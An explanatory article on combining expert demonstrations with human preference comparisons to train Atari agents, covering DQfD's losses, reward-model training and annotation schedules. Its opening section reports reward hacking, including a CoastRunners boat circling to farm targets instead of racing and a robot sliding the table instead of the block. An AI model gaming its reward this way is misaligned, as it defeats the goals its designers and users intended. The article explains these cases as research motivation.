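# Combining expert demonstrations and human preferences to train Atari agents

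## What problem was the combination meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify that reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, tested a substitute for a hand-written reward on Atari video games. The agents never received the game score. Each agent first copied an expert's recorded play, then improved by maximising a reward function that a neural network had learned from comparisons of short clips.

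### Reinforcement learning in one game

In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and earns points for each brick that breaks. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues turned this game and six others into learning problems with the same few parts.

At each moment the agent receives an *observation*, the pixels of the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. It then picks an *action*, a joystick position with or without the fire button. The *reward* is the resulting change in the score, which is positive when a brick breaks and zero most of the time. The agent in the 2018 work follows the same cycle. It makes one decision, called an agent step, for every four frames of the game, or about 15 decisions per second.

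The rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes is its *policy*. A sequence of observations and actions from one stretch of play is a *trajectory*. A good policy cannot simply chase the next reward, because moving the paddle earns nothing at the time; the points come later, when the ball reaches the wall. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

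$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The 2018 experiments used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a point that arrives 100 agent steps later (a little under seven seconds) is worth about 0.37 of an immediate point.

Learning starts from more or less random behaviour. Mnih and colleagues had their agent act entirely at random at first, then reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames. Random play is enough to start learning in Breakout, because the paddle sometimes hits the ball and breaks a few bricks, which gives the algorithm some rewards to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from picking up a key in the opening room. Reaching it takes a long, exact sequence of climbs and jumps, so random play almost never finds a reward. Researchers call games like this hard-exploration games.

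### Why the reward is often missing

Unlike Atari games, most useful tasks don't come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function would be.

A designer can always write a reward function that roughly fits the task. The agent then maximises that function, which may be quite different from what the designer wanted. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) recount two cases from simulation in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. A robot meant to slide a block along a table learned to slide the table, and a car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles. Raising the reward through behaviour that does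 not serve the intended goal is called reward hacking.

A game's built-in score can also reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score counts targets hit along the route, not progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

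The difficulty persists in more recent examples. A programmer may be able to state a goal exactly and still have no usable reward for the agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu, et al., 2026) discusses NetHack, a dungeon game in which a program can easily detect the final goal, but agents reach it so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches them nothing. Developers reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

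The OpenAI post on CoastRunners suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and learning from human feedback on the agent's behaviour. The 2018 method combines these two approaches, each of which has its own literature.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. One use for it is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to output the action the expert took at each recorded screen, without using a reward.

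The other use is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from the recording. IRL assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing some reward, more or less competently, and searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour looks close to optimal. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use that function to train a policy. This is appealing because a reward function also applies in situations the demonstrator never visited. However, the search has no unique answer. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal.

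Both uses need somebody who can already do the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the burden in terms of credit assignment, which means working out which past actions led to a result. A demonstrator has to have solved that problem before playing, whereas a judge only has to look at the result. For robots the obstacle is often physical. A person steering an arm with seven joints through a controller with fewer degrees of freedom produces clumsy recordings, whatever motion they intended. People may also want an agent to behave differently from how they do. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that passengers prefer an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves.

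Imitation is also limited by the demonstrator's skill. An agent that copies perfectly plays only as well as the expert, and in practice copies do worse. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues trained agents on recordings of a human playing 42 Atari games. Imitation alone did worse than the human in every game. At Breakout and Pong, the human was much weaker than an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the score, so even a perfect copy would have been a poor player. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has the same limit, according to Brown and colleagues, because choosing a reward function to justify the demonstrations sets the demonstrator's performance as the target.

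### Learning from preferences

A preference is a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another. Christiano and colleagues built a training loop around such judgements. As the policy plays, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much reward as possible, but the reward comes from a second neural network, the *reward model*, instead of from the game. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent play and shows them in pairs to an annotator, who marks one clip as better, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. The contractors in these experiments took three to five seconds per comparison. The system trains the reward model to predict a higher total reward for the clips people preferred. The policy then trains on the updated predictions, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for comparison. All of these steps run concurrently.

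The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that preference learning resembles inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because both infer a hidden reward function, IRL from what people do and preference learning from what they choose. With preferences, an annotator only needs to recognise good behaviour, so people can teach tasks they could not perform, and the agent is not limited to the annotator's level of skill. This relies on behaviour being easier to judge than to perform. Leike and colleagues state this as an assumption, which they expect to hold for many tasks but not all.

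Ibarz and colleagues identified two weaknesses in learning from preferences alone.

The first problem is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) also observe in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Ibarz and colleagues estimate 750 comparisons per hour of annotation, yielding "a few hundred bits per hour" from each person. An hour of recorded play at 15 decisions per second contains 54,000 actions, each chosen from 18 possibilities. Successive actions are highly repetitive, so multiplying those figures would overstate the information in the recording, but it still holds about seventy times as many data points as the hour of comparisons.

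The second weakness is that the annotator sees only clips of the agent's own play. If the agent stays near the starting point, the clips all look much the same, and the annotator can say little beyond "equal". The reward model learns almost nothing from such answers, so it doesn't reward the agent for going anywhere new, and the next batch of clips looks like the last. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and favoured pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed, but this helps only up to a point because the clips can only show behaviour the agent has already produced.

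### The hypothesis of 2018

Ibarz and colleagues proposed that each kind of feedback could make up for the other's weaknesses. An agent that has copied an expert, even imperfectly, gets past the starting area, so its clips differ in ways that an annotator can judge. Demonstrations would also save human time, since they convey much more information per hour than comparisons. Once comparisons have given the reward model a rough estimate of people's preferences, reinforcement learning can correct the agent's copying errors and, with luck, improve its play beyond the expert's.

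Researchers had combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning before. In the same paper that documented the weakness of pure imitation, Hester and colleagues presented deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which trains first on recordings of an expert and then on the agent's own experience. But DQfD uses the true game reward to improve on the expert. The 2018 method replaces that reward with the output of a reward model, so in principle it can be used for tasks that have no reward.

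### Why Atari

A method for tasks without a reward is hard to evaluate on such tasks, because there is nothing to measure the result against. Atari games have a score, which the experimenter can hide from the agent during training and then use to evaluate how well it played.

The games also form a broad and fairly neutral collection. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released the software that most Atari research uses. They argued that test problems should be varied, interesting and made by an independent party, so that researchers don't design tests to suit their algorithms. Commercial developers wrote more than 500 games for the console, from shooters to puzzles, for human players. Ibarz and colleagues chose nine games, six from earlier work and three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) that they added because they are hard to explore.

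To hide the score shown on the screen, Ibarz and colleagues covered it with a black patch. They also withheld the signals that normally mark a lost life or the end of a game, either of which would hint at how the agent was doing. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) later supported the decision to cover the score. It found that a reward model for the submarine game Seaquest, trained with the score visible, depended most consistently on that part of the screen. A change in those pixels was enough to predict a reward, without reading the digits.

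Most of the 2018 experiments also used the hidden score to replace the human annotator with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that answers each comparison by checking which clip earned more points. This made it easier to run many controlled experiments, but the score did reach those agents indirectly, through a few thousand answers. Using the oracle also equates the annotator's preferences with the game's score. Human annotators may disagree with the score, and sometimes they should, as in CoastRunners.

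### The order of events

Hester and colleagues first posted DQfD in April 2017, and Christiano and colleagues posted their preference method that June. A team that included three people from the preference paper combined the two methods in November 2018. In the same month, Leike and colleagues published a broader research programme, which proposed learned reward models as a general way to build agents that do what their users intend.

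Two different responses appeared in 2019. In April, Brown and colleagues presented T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and is meant to outperform all of them. In June, Palan and colleagues presented DemPref, a robotics method that uses demonstrations to make a rough first estimate of the reward, then refines it with comparisons. They considered the Atari approach to need too much data when a person must steer a physical robot for every recording, so they assumed a much simpler form of reward and had the robot choose its questions carefully. Bıyık and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the DemPref team, posted an extended study of that method online in June 2020.

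## How does deep Q-learning from demonstrations work?

DQfD builds on deep Q-learning, the method that Mnih and colleagues applied to Atari in 2013. A deep Q-learning agent learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. DQfD first trains the agent on the expert's recorded play, then on a mixture of the recordings and the agent's own experience.

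### Q-values and the Bellman equation

A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For an Atari agent, the state is the stack of four frames it observes. A neural network, the Q-network, receives these frames and outputs a Q-value for each of the 18 actions.

The Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

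$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and 𝔼 is the average over possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Training uses this equation to correct the network's estimates. Suppose the network values an action at 1.5, the action earns no immediate reward, and the best action in the next state has a value of 2.0. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 1.98, so the estimate is 0.48 too low and the update raises it. This gap is called the *temporal-difference error*. Over many corrections, the value of a distant reward spreads back, step by step, to the actions that led to it.

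Deep Q-learning needs two further parts to keep this process stable. The *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Training draws batches from the whole buffer because consecutive frames are nearly alike, and learning from them in order would bias the network towards recent experience. The *target network* is an older copy of the Q-network that supplies the next-state values on the right-hand side of the equation. Without it, every update would shift the target along with the estimate. DQfD refreshes the copy every 10,000 updates. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes a new Atari agent that still uses both parts.

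### Why Q-learning on recordings fails

A demonstration in DQfD includes the rewards the expert earned, so each recorded step has the same form as a step of the agent's own play. The recordings can therefore go in the replay buffer, but Hester and colleagues explain why running ordinary Q-learning on them before the agent starts playing does not work.

At each recorded screen, the expert took one of 18 possible actions, and the recording contains only the result of that action. The Q-values of the other 17 are therefore *ungrounded*, meaning they depend only on the network's random starting weights and its generalisation from other screens. Some of them will be far too high.

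The max operator in the Bellman equation then spreads the error. Suppose the expert climbs down a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, an action worth 1.0, but the network assigns 3.0 to jumping off, a fatal move that appears nowhere in the recordings. The update for the preceding step takes the largest value available on the ladder, 3.0, and pulls that step's value towards 2.97. The step before moves towards 2.94, and so on back through the recording. An agent playing the game would eventually try the jump, lose a life and correct the estimate, but it cannot do this while training only on recordings.

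### The large-margin loss

The remedy is an extra term in the training objective, which Hester and colleagues took from earlier research on learning with expert demonstrations:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the expert's action in state s. The margin l(a_E, a) is zero for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only if the expert's action has a Q-value at least 0.8 higher than each alternative.

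In a state with three actions, the network might value the expert's action at 1.0 and the other two at 1.5 and 0.4. Adding a margin of 0.8 raises those two to 2.3 and 1.2, while the expert's action stays at 1.0. The largest value is now 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3. If the other values don't change, the loss falls to zero once the expert's action reaches 2.3. But training also lowers the value of the overvalued action, since this reduces the loss just as fast as raising the expert's. The loss would also be zero if the expert's action rose to 1.65 and the overvalued one fell to 0.85.

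Once jumping off the ladder has a lower value than climbing down, the max operator selects the value of the expert's action on that screen. The demonstrations record what happened after that action, so the update for the preceding step uses a value grounded in data. The agent also imitates the expert, because its policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. This is useful when the expert plays well, but it can limit the agent's performance when the demonstrations are poor.

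The margin loss constrains the gap between action values on one screen, but not how values on successive screens relate. A network trained with this loss alone could copy the expert yet have Q-values that are useless for predicting reward, which would leave reinforcement learning without sound estimates to start from. DQfD therefore includes the Bellman equation in the objective from the beginning.

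### The four losses together

The full objective is a weighted sum, in which only the last term has a weight other than 1:

$$J = J_{DQ} + J_n + J_E + 0.00001\, J_{L2}$$

The first term, J_DQ, is the one-step loss, which is the square of the temporal-difference error described above. DQfD computes it using *double Q-learning*, in which the current network selects the best next action and the target network estimates that action's value. Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and using separate networks to select and evaluate the action reduces this bias.

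The second term, J_n, applies the same idea over ten steps. Its target adds up ten recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \gamma^{10}\max_a Q(s_{t+10},a)$$

The ten-step loss lets a reward affect the value of an action ten steps earlier in a single update, whereas the one-step loss needs a chain of updates. The ten-step loss therefore helps when the recordings are short and each reward has to be used to estimate the values of many earlier actions.

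J_E is the margin loss. The last term, J_L2, penalises large network weights, which discourages the network from memorising a small set of recordings.

Hester and colleagues also changed the scale of the rewards. Earlier deep Q-learning agents capped every reward at 1, so in the detective game Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points counted the same as one worth 10, although the human demonstrator knew the difference. DQfD replaces a reward r with sign(r) · log(1 + |r|), using the natural logarithm, which turns 10 points into about 2.4 and 25,000 points into about 10.1. Large rewards still count for more, but the numbers stay small enough for stable training. The margin of 0.8 applies to Q-values on this compressed scale.

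### From pre-training to play

Training begins with 750,000 updates on batches of demonstrations before the agent plays at all. It then plays by choosing the action with the highest Q-value, except for one random action in a hundred. DQfD can explore much less than the 2013 agent because the demonstrations already show how to reach some of the rewards.

The agent's own transitions now enter the replay buffer alongside the demonstrations. When the buffer is full, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently. The one-step, ten-step and L2 losses apply to all the data. The margin loss applies only to demonstrations, since the agent shouldn't learn to imitate its own mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues kept the permanent demonstrations and the margin loss in their 2018 method.

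A scheme called *prioritised replay* decides how often each transition comes up for training. The probability of drawing transition i depends on its priority p_i:

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

δ_i is the transition's most recent temporal-difference error, so the network trains more often on steps it predicts badly. The exponent α is 0.4, which softens the differences. The constant ε is 0.001 for the agent's transitions and 1.0 for demonstrations, and this difference is the demonstrations' priority bonus.

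The bonus matters most for steps that the network already predicts well. If a demonstration and an agent transition both have an error of zero, the demonstration comes up about 16 times as often (1,000 to the power 0.4), but if both have an error of 1, it comes up only about 1.3 times as often. The proportion of demonstrations in a batch therefore changes automatically with the errors. In most games it levelled off, but in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a jungle game with very few rewards and many penalties, it rose as training went on. Hester and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent reaching new screens, where the recordings become more useful.

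### The 2017 tests

Hester and colleagues chose 42 Atari games at random. One person played each game between three and twelve times. The demonstrations ranged from 5,574 transitions for Road Runner to 75,472 for Q-Bert, or about 6 to 84 minutes of play at 15 decisions per second. The agent received the true game reward throughout.

The tests compared DQfD with two other agents. One was a strong deep Q-learning agent that had prioritised replay and ten-step returns but no demonstrations. The other learned by imitation alone and never played during training. Each result is an average over four runs.

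DQfD's advantage was clearest early in training. Over the first million steps, it outscored the agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Hester and colleagues designed the algorithm mainly to perform well early because they had in mind systems such as data centres and vehicles, where no accurate simulator exists and an agent's mistakes during training have real consequences.

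The paper also reports that DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 games, although its results table puts DQfD slightly behind in one of them, Amidar (2,325 points against 2,341). Pure imitation never outplayed the human. In Road Runner, the game with the fewest demonstrations, DQfD scored about 50,200, compared with 20,200 for the best human demonstration.

The head start often did not last. Comparing each agent's best stretch of three million steps, the agent without demonstrations finished ahead on 22 of the 42 games, including Road Runner. Where ordinary exploration finds plenty of rewards, a long enough training run makes up for the missing recordings. The lasting gains were largest in games such as these four:

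| Game | Human demonstrations, worst to best | DQfD | Without demonstrations | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 3,662 to 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |

All four DQfD scores were higher than the best published results for deep reinforcement learning at the time. The previous best on Hero was 23,038. On Montezuma's Revenge it was 3,706, from an agent given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar screens, so DQfD scored only slightly higher there than a good exploration method.

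Hero is the only one of the four games in which the agent learned to outscore the human demonstrator. On Montezuma's Revenge, it earned about a seventh of the worst human score. On Private Eye, imitation alone did as well as the full algorithm, so reinforcement learning added no measurable improvement. The agent did worst relative to the human on Pitfall, where the paper's text reports a best score of 394 and its tables give 51 and 57, all far below the human's results.

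### Which parts of the algorithm mattered

Hester and colleagues tested the individual losses by removing them one at a time on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about ungrounded values. Removing the ten-step loss hurt early performance nearly as much.

They also compared DQfD with three existing ways to add demonstrations to deep Q-learning, giving each one prioritised replay and ten-step returns to make the comparison fair:

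- Replay Buffer Spiking fills the buffer with demonstrations at the start and then runs ordinary Q-learning, which gradually overwrites them.
- Human Experience Replay keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch, but has no loss that rewards imitation.
- Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories is close to DQfD, but uses a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, in place of the margin loss.

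DQfD did better than all three on both games, with the largest gap on Montezuma's Revenge. Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories came closest, far ahead of the two methods without an imitation loss. Evidently, the training objective has to favour the expert's actions; storing good examples in the buffer is not enough. The form of that objective may matter too. A cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the gap between the expert's action and the others, however large it already is, whereas the margin loss has no effect once the gap reaches 0.8, so the Bellman losses can then determine the values.

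These tests cover only two games, and they leave the contribution of pre-training unclear. Replay Buffer Spiking lacks pre-training, permanent demonstrations and an imitation loss, so its poor result does not show which omission mattered most. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) presented a successor to DQfD that dropped pre-training, fixed the share of demonstrations at a quarter of every batch and applied the margin loss only to the expert's best episode. The larger version of their agent did at least as well as DQfD on 40 of the same 42 games. It also collected experience from 128 copies of the game at once and planned over a much longer horizon, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training. Still, an agent can evidently reach high final scores without pre-training. Those scores do not show whether it can play well from its first move, which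 was the reason Hester and colleagues used pre-training.

### Scores since 2017

Later agents have far surpassed DQfD on some of these games. Pohlen and colleagues used five demonstrations per game to train the first deep reinforcement learning agent to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent also scored 3,997 on Pitfall. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) used no human demonstrations, and its agents averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall. The program searches for rewards by repeatedly resetting the game to promising earlier positions, then trains a policy on the best trajectories, which in effect serve as demonstrations.

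Progress has been slower for agents that have neither demonstrations nor the ability to reset the game. Lintunen and Machado report median scores of 5,108 on Montezuma's Revenge and 40,468 on Private Eye, close to what DQfD achieved in 2017. Their agent still earned no positive score on Pitfall. Their version of the games was harder because it sometimes randomly repeated the agent's previous action. DQfD's score on Hero remains high by recent standards. The best score among the agents listed in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) is 46,290, less than half of DQfD's.

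## How does the 2018 Atari method use both kinds of feedback?

Ibarz and colleagues used a version of DQfD in which stored transitions contain no reward. The reward model computes the reward whenever the algorithm needs it.

The policy and the reward model each depend on the other. To train the policy, DQfD needs a reward for every step of the expert's recordings, and the reward model supplies it. The reward model learns from comparisons, which are useful only if the clips show an agent that can already play a little. The training protocol resolves this by pre-training the policy twice, once before the reward model has learned anything and once after.

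### Preparation

The demonstrations are the human recordings that Hester and colleagues used in 2017. Each of the nine games has three to nine recorded episodes, which total from 10,475 transitions for Breakout to 75,472 for Q-Bert, or about 12 to 84 minutes of play.

The policy first trains on 20,000 batches of these transitions. The objective includes the margin loss, which favours the expert's actions, and the Q-learning losses, which need rewards. The reward model still has its random starting weights and outputs small random numbers, so the Q-learning losses carry no information about the task, and the policy is in effect only learning to copy the expert. The Q-learning losses also add some noise, which Ibarz and colleagues regard as a mild form of regularisation.

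This first policy then plays the game, and the program takes random clips from its play, each 25 agent steps long. The annotator compares 500 pairs of these clips. In some experiments the program also creates 1,000 automatic labels at this stage, each ranking a demonstration clip above an agent clip. All the labelled pairs go into the annotation buffer, and the reward model trains on 50,000 batches from it.

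The second pre-training stage lasts 60,000 batches and reuses the demonstrations, now with rewards from the trained reward model. With these rewards, the Q-learning losses can now spread the predicted value of a later event back to the expert's earlier actions. Without this stage, the agent would have started playing with Q-values fitted partly to noise. The two pre-training stages total 80,000 updates, compared with 750,000 in the original DQfD.

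### The main loop

Training then proceeds in 500 iterations of 100,000 agent steps, each equivalent to almost two hours of play. The total of 50 million steps would take about 39 days at normal game speed. Each iteration has the same four stages:

1. The policy plays and keeps learning, with one update for every four steps. The reward model stays fixed.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the new play.
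3. The annotator compares them, and the answers join the annotation buffer.
4. The reward model trains on 6,250 batches from the whole buffer, old answers included.

The synthetic oracle gave feedback immediately after each iteration. Human annotators worked in sessions about six hours apart, and the agent completed around 12 iterations between sessions. The agent could therefore play for more than a million steps before anyone judged its latest behaviour.

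The human annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. They followed the approach of Christiano and colleagues, who told annotators to play the game for five minutes and then pick the clip "in which better things happen". Annotators were to judge only what they could see in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there, including how many lives it had left. This rule suits the reward model, which must predict each answer from only the screens in the two clips.

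The synthetic oracle makes finer distinctions than a person would, picking a winner even when two nearly identical clips differ by one point. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, asked whether many pairs were as close as 23 points against 24, a gap that a human would hardly notice. Such pairs do occur in Enduro, a racing game in which points build up continuously with the car's speed.

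### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model outputs one number for each observation, but the annotator judges whole clips. To connect the two, Ibarz and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip and convert the two sums into a probability. If the predicted rewards add up to S₁ for the first clip and S₂ for the second, the predicted probability p that the annotator prefers the first is:

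$$p = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the probability that one beats the other. The sums have no discount factor, so an event counts equally whether it happens at the start or the end of a clip.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single pair is:

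$$-\left[\mu_1 \ln p + \mu_2 \ln (1-p)\right]$$

The total loss is the sum of the losses for all pairs in the annotation buffer. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the annotator preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The program discards pairs that the annotator could not compare.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The formula gives a probability of p = e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.731 that the annotator prefers the first. To allow for mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which changes the probability to 0.9p + 0.05 = 0.708. If the annotator did prefer the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345. If the annotator preferred the second, the loss is −ln 0.292 = 1.231, and training pushes the two sums towards the opposite order. If the annotator rated the clips equal, the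 loss is 0.788, slightly above the 0.693 it would be if the predicted sums were equal.

The error allowance matters most when the model is confident. Suppose the sums differ by 10 and the annotator presses the wrong key. Without the allowance, the loss for that pair would be about 10, and training would distort the rewards to fit one mistake. With it, the loss is about 3, the maximum possible. Christiano and colleagues, who introduced this adjustment, reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is.

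The model can learn which moments make a clip better from many pairs, even though a single answer does not identify them. Each update raises the predicted reward of every screen in the preferred clip and lowers it for every screen in the other. In Breakout, ordinary screens of the ball in mid-air appear about as often in preferred clips as in the others, so the changes to their predicted reward roughly cancel. Screens in which a brick breaks appear mostly in preferred clips, so their predicted reward rises.

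Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per comparison but less so per frame. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.

### The design of the reward model

The reward model is a small convolutional network that takes the same input as the policy, four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a single number. It doesn't receive the agent's action because, according to the paper, adding the action did not improve performance. In a game, the effects of an action usually show up on the screen soon afterwards, and a human annotator watching a video can't see which action the agent chose either.

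Overfitting is a serious risk with so few labels. The initial training draws 50,000 batches of 16 pairs from a buffer that may hold only 500, so the network sees each training pair about 2,500 times. It could easily memorise the answers without learning what makes play good. Ibarz and colleagues used several safeguards:

- They held back a fraction 1/e of the labelled pairs, about 37 percent, for validation. When the loss on these pairs rose more than 50 percent above the training loss, the program strengthened the penalty on large network weights. When the gap fell below 10 percent, it relaxed the penalty.
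- A second penalty, on the squares of the predicted rewards, kept the outputs close to zero unless the labels gave a reason for something else.
- Random noise on the input pixels and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made it harder to memorise individual clips.

The error allowance also helps, since it reduces the benefit of fitting every last answer.

Comparisons only partly determine the scale of the rewards. Adding a constant to the reward of every screen doesn't change any prediction, because all clips have the same length and both clips' total rewards rise equally. Doubling every reward changes how confident each prediction is, but not which clip is ahead. Deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of its rewards, so every 100,000 agent steps the program shifts and rescales the outputs to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation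 of 0.05 over the annotation buffer. Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment and report that it was important for stable training.

### Rewards for old experience

The changing reward model is a particular problem for Q-learning. The replay buffer holds up to a million of the agent's own transitions, collected over ten iterations. The reward model changes after each iteration, so a reward stored with a transition would soon be out of date. Christiano and colleagues had preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which learn from the agent's latest play and cope better with a changing reward.

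Ibarz and colleagues instead calculate rewards each time the algorithm draws a batch from the replay buffer, using the current reward model for every transition, including those from the demonstrations. If the reward model has just learned that a manoeuvre is bad, the agent can immediately start learning to avoid it from old experience, without trying it again. The replay priorities are less up to date, because each depends on the prediction error from the last time the algorithm drew that transition, possibly under an older reward model.

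The 2018 experiments did not measure how much this recomputation helped, but later work on simulated robots did. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) updated the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changed, which considerably improved performance on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The effect was smaller in *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several annotators who want different things. Its agent, a simulated running cheetah, did only modestly worse when it kept the outdated rewards. Even a modest gain is worth having, because recomputation requires no extra answers from the annotator.

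### Which clips to compare

The program picks clips uniformly at random, even though the reward model can already predict the outcome of many random pairs. Christiano and colleagues had instead favoured pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but this made results worse on some of their tasks. Ibarz and colleagues tried it too and found that it did no better than random choice and slowed down the training of the reward model, so they used a single model.

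Later results are mixed. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs helped on the four-legged robot but made no difference on two simpler ones. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, also found a benefit on the four-legged robot with a budget of 2,000 comparisons. The uncertain pairs led to better policies there even though the simulated annotator labeled more of them as ties.

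Random choice has worked well for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an uncertainty-based method on models of up to seven billion parameters. Judges preferred the trained model's answers little or no more often with the uncertainty-based method, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some training runs from collapsing with one fragile model. The study tested only one alternative to random choice, but together with the robotics results, its findings suggest that careful selection helps on some hard tasks and is a poor default elsewhere.

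### How many comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues tested four labelling schedules. The full schedule has 500 comparisons before the main loop and 6,300 during it. The others divide both numbers by 2, 4 or 6. The last column of the table uses their estimate of 750 comparisons per hour.

| Schedule | Initial comparisons | Total comparisons | Automatic labels, where used | Hours of annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
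| Full | 500 | 6,800 | 1,000 | 9.1 |
| Half | 250 | 3,400 | 500 | 4.5 |
| Quarter | 125 | 1,700 | 250 | 2.3 |
| Sixth | 83 | 1,133 | 167 | 1.5 |

The comparisons become less frequent as training goes on. After T agent steps, the rate is roughly proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), so it halves by step five million and ends at about an eleventh of its starting value. On the full schedule, this means about 50 pairs after the first iteration and five after the last. According to Christiano and colleagues, this kind of schedule balances early comparisons, which give the agent a sound reward from the start, against later ones, which are needed when the agent reaches situations the reward model was not trained on.

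Even the full schedule covers very little of the agent's experience. Each comparison involves two clips of 25 steps, so 6,800 comparisons cover at most 6,800 × 2 × 25 = 340,000 agent steps, or 0.68 percent of the 50 million steps in a training run. The smallest schedule covers about 0.1 percent. The annotator gives one answer for every 50 of these steps instead of scoring each one. For the remaining steps, the agent relies on the reward model to generalise.

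### What the environment conceals

The black patch over the score hides the most obvious clue to the reward, but the end of a game is also a clue. Atari agents normally receive a signal when they lose a life or the game ends, and the learning algorithm assigns zero value to everything afterwards. An agent can learn a good deal from this signal alone.

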